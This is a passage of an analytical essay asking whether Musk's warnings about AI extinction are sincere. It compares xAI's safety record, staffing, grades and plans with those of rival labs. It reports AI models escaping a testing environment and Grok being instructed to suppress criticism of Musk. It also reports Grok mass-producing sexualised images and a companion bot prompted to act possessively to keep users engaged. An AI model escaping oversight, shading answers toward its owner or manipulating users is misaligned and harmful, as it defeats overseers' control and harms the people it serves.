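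The companies also faced political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced models. Berkowitz suggests that pacing may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. An owner worried about that would have endorsed pacing regardless of whether his laboratory was behind or he was afraid of AI.

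### What he has done since

Musk risked nothing by agreeing with Amodei on 12 September. Agreeing became riskier two days later, when President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". SpaceX depends on government contracts, so defending the idea against Trump would have been stronger evidence of Musk's sincerity than the original post. The commentator Aldo Grech, in *Dario Is Right* (2026), accuses both Musk and Altman of saying nothing in its defence after that. This is unfair to Musk if it means he dropped the subject, because his podcast remarks came out the same day. But those remarks were about the danger, and he is not known to have answered Trump.

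On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) does not list the companies that signed, so it leaves unclear whether SpaceX was among them. Self-policing is closer to what Musk had proposed in July than to what Amodei wanted. In October Musk told Isaacson that he could do nothing to stop AI from becoming a threat.

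Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He now wanted Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Under his plan, the government could also block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

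VandeHei and Allen describe "all the top labs" as speaking out that day, but they mention Musk only for his support in September. He is not known to have taken a position on the November proposals. They were writing in early December, so he may still take one. His silence is a little more telling than it would have been in September, because these proposals would bind xAI by law.

xAI is also not known to have slowed anything. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, by Amodei's account. A company that has fallen behind might reasonably answer that the leaders should stop first. Even so, xAI could have admitted outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to, without giving up any ground.

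### How much the pattern can show

| Date | xAI's position | His view of the danger | What he asked of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No model | Serious | A pause of at least six months |
| 2025 | Level with the leaders, briefly first | 20% chance of annihilation | No slowdown; did not sign the October statement |
| July 2026 | Behind | Serious | Peer review by rivals |
| September 2026 | Behind | About a 10% chance of extinction | Slower development |

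Musk's view of the danger hardly changes in this table, so it does not seem to depend on how xAI is doing. But his requests roughly fit the accusation, because he asked for a slowdown only when he was behind.

That is much weaker evidence than it looks. If Musk had decided by tossing a coin in 2023, 2025 and 2026 whether to call for a slowdown, he would have produced this pattern of yes, no, yes one time in eight. A believer who reacted to events might have produced it too, since GPT-4 had just come out in March 2023 and OpenAI's models had just escaped in 2026. Suppose a strategist had a 60% chance of behaving this way and a believer a 40% chance. Someone who began with even odds would then move only from 50% to 60% in favour of the strategist. (These numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks 2025 had plenty of bad news would put the believer's chance lower.)

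The choice of dates also affects the conclusion. Musk was behind in August 2024, when he supported a safety bill but did not ask for a pause, and in July 2026, when he asked only for peer review. Anyone who used just those two dates for the times he was behind would conclude that his position in the race makes no difference to his warnings.

His opinions of particular competitors follow his business interests more closely. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil' Amid Race Posts* reported that he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. In May Anthropic became his tenant, and by July he was writing that he had been "clearly wrong" about it. Anthropic had also released much better models in the meantime, but better performance doesn't make a model less evil, and it should worry someone who fears AI more.

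### The computing deal with Anthropic

Cloud contracts that SpaceX signed in the second quarter of 2026 brought in $1.6 billion by the end of June, more than half of its AI business's revenue for the quarter. They include the May deal with Anthropic for the first Colossus site. Google is also a tenant, so Anthropic probably paid less than the full $1.6 billion in the first eight weeks.

The deal means Musk can slow Anthropic without a law or an open letter, by no longer renting it chips. When the subject of whether he could "kill" the company came up on X in July, he answered, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". Renting Anthropic a data centre makes most sense for someone who wants the money. The extra chips help the leader go faster, so a man who wanted above all to hold back his strongest competitor, or to slow the race, would not have rented them out.

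A slowdown could therefore both help and hurt his businesses. It might help Grok catch up, but a laboratory that trains less may also want fewer chips when its contract ends. That loss might be small, because Anthropic also needs chips to run its existing models for customers, which Amodei did not propose to limit. A long pause could hurt SpaceX's shareholders more, since the AI business supplied just over half of the company's revenue in the third quarter and they bought their shares expecting that business to grow.

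How much Grok would gain depends on what the companies limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, xAI's scores 80, and each company normally gains 10 points a quarter, so xAI is two quarters behind. If everyone must stop at 110, the leader gets there in one quarter and xAI catches up two quarters later. If each company may gain only 5 points a quarter, the gap stays at 20 points, so xAI is four quarters behind rather than two. OpenAI's November proposal resembles the first kind of limit. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the second, because each company would have to wait before using its own new model to build another.

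Musk's statement that "Dario is right" was not clearly good for xAI. He endorsed a general direction, and some ways of carrying it out would have kept him at his existing position in the race. The accusation that his warnings serve his interests is hard to test because he has interests on both sides. A critic can attribute his support for a slowdown to his interest in Grok, and his opposition to one to his interest in the rent.

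### The sceptics and the reply

Legum suspects that the whole industry is using safety as a pretext. He calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign in September that Anthropic was holding back. Amodei later disclosed the six-week delay, which at least partly answers that second criticism. Legum also notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres while Chinese companies released models that did much of the same work at a fraction of the cost.

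Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist whom Legum quotes, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI panicked because cheap rivals were spoiling their plans to sell shares. In his view, they want the government to ban competing open-source models, which anyone can download, in the name of safety. The argument can be stretched to cover Musk, who also competes with those models and whose tenants must earn enough to pay him. But SpaceX had already sold its shares in June. OpenAI gave up its plan to go public in 2026, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to rescue the sale.

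David Sacks made a similar charge on 12 September, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". In November he objected that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules while companies with many small models cannot. xAI is large enough to absorb those costs.

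Musk's defenders can reply that the leading companies said the same as he did. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, while it was a front-runner, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If being behind were the main reason to want a slowdown, Amodei and Altman should have been the least likely to ask for one. Their agreement makes it more likely that Musk was responding to something all three could see, whether the danger or the mood in Washington.

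This does not clear him entirely, because leaders in the race have their own reasons to like regulation, and people can support the same proposal from different motives. Their actions differ more clearly than their statements. Anthropic put off training a model, OpenAI put off selling its shares, and both promised to let outsiders watch them work. Musk, like Hassabis, said on 12 September that he agreed, but made no such promise.

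## Whether building xAI contradicts the warnings

Critics also have a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on when Musk gave his warnings or how xAI was doing at the time:

1. Musk says that AI may kill everyone.
2. Someone who believed that would not speed AI up.
3. By running xAI, Musk speeds AI up.
4. So Musk does not believe that AI may kill everyone.

The first premise is true, though his recent estimates of the chance are only about 10 to 20%.

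The third is mostly true. *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a clip of Musk promising that xAI will be "the fastest moving AGI company out there". Grok 4 briefly led the field in July 2025, which gave OpenAI and Google another competitor to beat. But a former employee told The Verge that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never got clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. A lab that copies its rivals adds less to the race than one that overtakes them. By late 2026 Musk may be speeding AI up more by renting chips to Anthropic, which he has called the leader, than by building his own models.

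The second premise is much weaker because people often act against their beliefs and some think that building AI is the best way to make it safe.

### Hypocrisy and insincerity

A doctor who smokes can sincerely tell her patients that cigarettes kill. She is a hypocrite because she does not live by her belief, but she still holds it. If she privately thought cigarettes were harmless, her warning would be insincere even if she had never smoked.

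Musk could be a hypocrite in the same way. He might fear AI and still build it because he is ambitious, hates losing to Altman, or is curious. At the launch of Grok 4, he said he would like to be alive to see even a bad outcome, which suggests that fear is only one of his feelings about AI.

The comparison is too kind to Musk in one respect. The doctor mostly harms herself, whereas a dangerous AI would kill people who never agreed to the risk, including Musk's own children. Few people could knowingly take that risk out of weakness. Someone who believes the danger is real and keeps building AI probably has a justification that satisfies him, and Musk has offered one for years.

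### "A participant than a spectator"

In another clip in the same video, Musk says that AI is "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant than a spectator". Taken literally, this is only a preference, which he could hold without thinking that his participation improves how AI develops.

In April 2026, Musk testified in court, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," as quoted in *Everything You Missed From Elon Musk’s Testimony in the OpenAI Trial*. He said this would prevent a "Terminator" future. He was more cautious with Isaacson that October, claiming only that he might be able to steer the technology.

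The defence therefore requires both that others will build powerful AI whatever Musk does and that his taking part makes the result safer. The first claim is plausible, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all ahead of him in 2023 and would have carried on without him. But it makes the second harder to defend, because if xAI is too small to affect how fast AI arrives, it may also be too small to make it safer.

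In an example with invented numbers, AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if Musk stays out. If he joins, the extra competition makes every laboratory hurry, and the danger from each rival's system rises to 21%. If xAI has a 10% chance of building the first superintelligence, the danger from its system would have to be below 11% for Musk's entry to reduce the overall risk.

The rivals then contribute 90% of 21%, or 18.9 percentage points, to the total danger. For the total to stay below 20%, xAI must contribute less than 1.1 points, so its own system must have less than an 11% chance of killing everyone, about half the chance for a rival's system. If xAI were as safe as the others, Musk would have raised the danger to 21% by joining.

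Musk might also do some good by influencing other companies. In July 2026 he proposed peer review for leading laboratories, and he could hardly have offered to take part without owning one. But unless other companies adopted his ideas, this benefit would be small compared with the harm of a faster race.

### OpenAI and Anthropic give similar reasons

Altman made the same case to Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI. The leading companies still give much the same reason for not stopping alone. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic has since abandoned that promise, arguing that the danger depends on several developers and that strict precautions by one of them might be counterproductive. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor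 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

If the second premise were true, Amodei and Altman would be insincere too, along with every employee who works on AI while saying it could kill everyone. This is hard to believe. People evidently can believe in the danger and build AI anyway. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the danger, and Jacob Coxon's account of what senior people say in private also suggests real fear.

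If building AI while warning about it shows that Musk is insincere, it shows the same about all of these people, so the argument gives no reason to single him out. Their justification could still be a bad one, since a whole industry can share a convenient mistake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from Altman's testimony that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground.

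Musk could differ from the others in how he runs xAI. Someone who builds AI because he thinks his competitors are careless should take more care than they do and spend more on safety. AI companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, so outsiders have to judge the companies by their staff, documents and products.

### How xAI compares with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. xAI came seventh with an F, averaging 0.65 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.

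| What the experts graded | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Harm the products already do | F | B- | C | C |
| Written safety frameworks | D | B- | C+ | C |
| Plans for controlling superhuman AI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and protection of whistleblowers | F | B | C | C- |
| Openness with the public | D | B+ | B- | B- |

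The fourth row covers the danger Musk warns about, and no company scores well on it. The reviewers found that even the three leaders lacked an explicit strategy for controlling such systems. Those companies scored higher than xAI mainly because they had done more research on the problem and supported outside researchers. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found "gaping holes" in its testing. For example, xAI had published no results on how well its models could do AI research, an ability that might let them speed up their own improvement.

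xAI had done better in December 2025, when it came fourth of eight companies with a D, according to Fortune (2025). Part of its fall may come from changes in the index. The institute added questions about major incidents and military use, and xAI did not return its questionnaire, though it had done so for the previous edition. The graders rely mostly on public evidence, so they may mark down a secretive company for precautions it has taken but not disclosed.

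They were probably not prejudiced against Musk. Stuart Russell, one of the seven, had testified for him against OpenAI that spring. Another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which had supported his request for an injunction.

xAI has also been late with its safety documents. In May 2024 it joined other companies at a summit in Seoul in promising to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a public safety report, as it had with earlier versions, Fortune (2025) reported. It has since begun to publish such reports, which it calls model cards.

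xAI's plan for managing catastrophic risks also took longer than promised. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and said an update would follow within three months. The final version came six months after the draft, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025). It covered malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds that the company "may utilize". Such plans are more than publicity, because legislators increasingly use them as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

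### Safety staff

For most of 2025, xAI had two or three people working to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) attributes this figure to two people with knowledge of the company, and reports that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff on similar teams. xAI was younger than those companies, but it had hundreds of "AI tutors" labelling Grok's answers.

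xAI could have afforded more safety researchers. Fifty more, at a hypothetical but generous salary of $1 million a year each, would have cost $50 million a year, less than 1% of what Musk's AI business lost in 2025.

Three senior employees from the small group that oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour then announced their departures in early December 2025. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), by which time half of the twelve founders had gone. According to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, all the founders except Musk have now left, and so have more than 50 researchers and engineers since SpaceX bought the company. Most of these people did not work on safety, and Ba left on friendly terms, so the departures alone are not evidence of a dispute about safety.

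One former employee, speaking anonymously, told The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another, also anonymous, said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Unhappy former employees may exaggerate, but the number of safety staff supports their account.

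### Grok's failures in 2025 and 2026

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, less than two days before the launch of Grok 4, an engineer accidentally gave the version of Grok on X a set of standing instructions that xAI had shelved. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and calling itself "MechaHitler". After an earlier scandal, xAI was supposed to have people monitoring Grok around the clock. But according to 80,000 Hours, the company took more than 16 hours to switch off Grok's written replies, and even then it did not know about the engineer's mistake.

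The posts killed no one, but for most of a day xAI, whose owner fears losing control of AI, did not know which instructions its own chatbot was following. Checking those instructions would be one of the easiest precautions against a more capable system going wrong.

The second major failure lasted longer and had more warning signs. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and fake sexual images of real women began to spread much faster than before. Minnesota's attorney general has cited an estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some apparently of children. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal images. One person who worked on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

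The same article gives a commercial reason for the lack of caution. Musk had been pressing employees to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had released an animated companion, Ani, instructed to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to demand the user's adoration. During the scandal, daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and four people who say Grok made sexual images of them have proposed a class action, which xAI wants to move to Texas (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

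### xAI's replies

Musk said in January 2026 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true even if the estimates are right, because they count sexualised images, not only naked ones. He also said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixes the problem when users trick Grok into doing so. But a few tricks are unlikely to have produced millions of images. xAI first limited image generation to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing where such pictures are illegal. It also advertised new safety jobs.

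Musk answered the complaints about staffing by saying that "everyone's job is safety". According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, he said that Tesla and SpaceX make safe cars and rockets without a large separate safety department, and that such departments often exist only to reassure outsiders.

This may well be his real opinion. He was already complaining in private about "fig leaf" safety work by January 2018, more than five years before he founded xAI. But the comparison leaves out government regulation. SpaceX needs a licence to launch a rocket and Tesla has to recall unsafe cars, while xAI can release a new Grok without a licence. Engineers also learn from rockets that explode, but if Musk is right about superintelligence, there could be no chance to learn from the first serious failure.

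The company's latest safety plan took effect on 30 June 2026, too late for the index. In it, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. The plan covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes tests for deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users). It is broader than the August 2025 plan, but it gives no figures for its thresholds, and its very short governance section does little to address the reviewers' complaint that nobody at xAI had clear authority over such decisions.

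In the plan, xAI also treats Musk's main fear as doubtful. It calls the exact ways people might lose control of AI "speculative" and says a superintelligence "hypothetically might" escape its developers. In the previous version, xAI (2025) wrote that better hacking abilities would increase the risk of "a rogue AI". The new version keeps that sentence but replaces the rogue AI with the risk that hostile people will use the model in a cyberattack.

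The cautious wording is strange in a plan from Musk's own company, even though its lawyers may have preferred it and nobody can specify such scenarios exactly. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of their testing environment.

### What he said in court

Musk's testimony at the trial made the contradiction harder to defend. He said that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. He later acknowledged that xAI is also a for-profit company. Axios reported that he avoided explaining this because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and securities rules limited what he could say.

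xAI cannot be safe by the standard Musk set for OpenAI. In May 2023, two months after incorporating xAI, he told CNBC that he disagreed with companies profiting from AI (Pastis). When Savitt asked why he had not started another nonprofit since leaving OpenAI, Musk answered that he thought he had started one "but they stole it". This explains his anger better than his decision to make xAI a for-profit company, since nothing OpenAI did prevented him from founding a second charity. He could say that no charity can raise the billions a frontier laboratory needs, but Altman gave the same reason for changing OpenAI's structure, and Musk was suing him over that change.

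Savitt also asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the report a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The name may have confused him, but *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* counts this as an admission that he did not know what these reports were, although xAI issues them. If he had started xAI to make AI safer, he would probably have read some of them.

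Judge Gonzalez Rogers raised the contradiction on 30 April, when the lawyers were arguing over how much the jury should hear about human extinction and she was explaining why she wanted to keep the subject out of the trial. She told Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. Reports of her wording differ, and in TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* she also calls this "ironic". Her remark described the inconsistency fairly, but she made no finding that Musk was lying about the risks, and the jury later decided the case on the time limit alone.

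### Disbelief, a different theory of safety, or neglect

xAI's weak precautions against a catastrophe are poor evidence of whether Musk believes in one. Disbelief could explain them, since he would have no reason to pay for safety staff if he thought AI was harmless. But xAI was just as careless about dangers that nobody doubts. Musk did not need to believe in human extinction to know that sexual images of children are illegal and that a chatbot praising Hitler would embarrass him days before a launch, yet he prevented neither.

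Musk's theory of safety could explain some of the record. He thinks the main danger comes from training AI to say untrue things. When he announced his plan for "TruthGPT", which became xAI, he said political correctness was another way of being untruthful. On this view, much of what his competitors call safety makes their models more dangerous, and an index that rewards it measures the wrong thing.

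A fair test of this theory is whether xAI puts truth first even when that is inconvenient. In February 2025 someone at the company instructed Grok to suppress claims that Musk spread misinformation, and users found out. That July, Grok 4 seemed to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Ani's jealousy, which xAI wrote to keep people talking, and fake nude photographs also conflict with putting truth first. The tests for deception in the 2026 plan do fit the theory, but other laboratories run such tests too. A belief in truth-seeking also doesn't explain why nobody noticed the wrong instructions for hours.

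Neglect explains more of the record than either of the other two explanations. xAI was trying to catch up quickly, Musk wanted more users, and he distrusted departments whose job is to say no. Someone can be sincere in warning about AI and still be negligent in this way, especially if he believes a laboratory is safe because he runs it. He would then see less need for the outside checks he wants for other people's AI.

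This leaves his justification for building xAI weak. In the invented example, xAI had to be about twice as safe as its rivals for Musk to reduce the danger by joining them. On the public evidence, it is less safe than the three leading laboratories, so by joining them he has probably made AI more dangerous, even if he sincerely believes the opposite.
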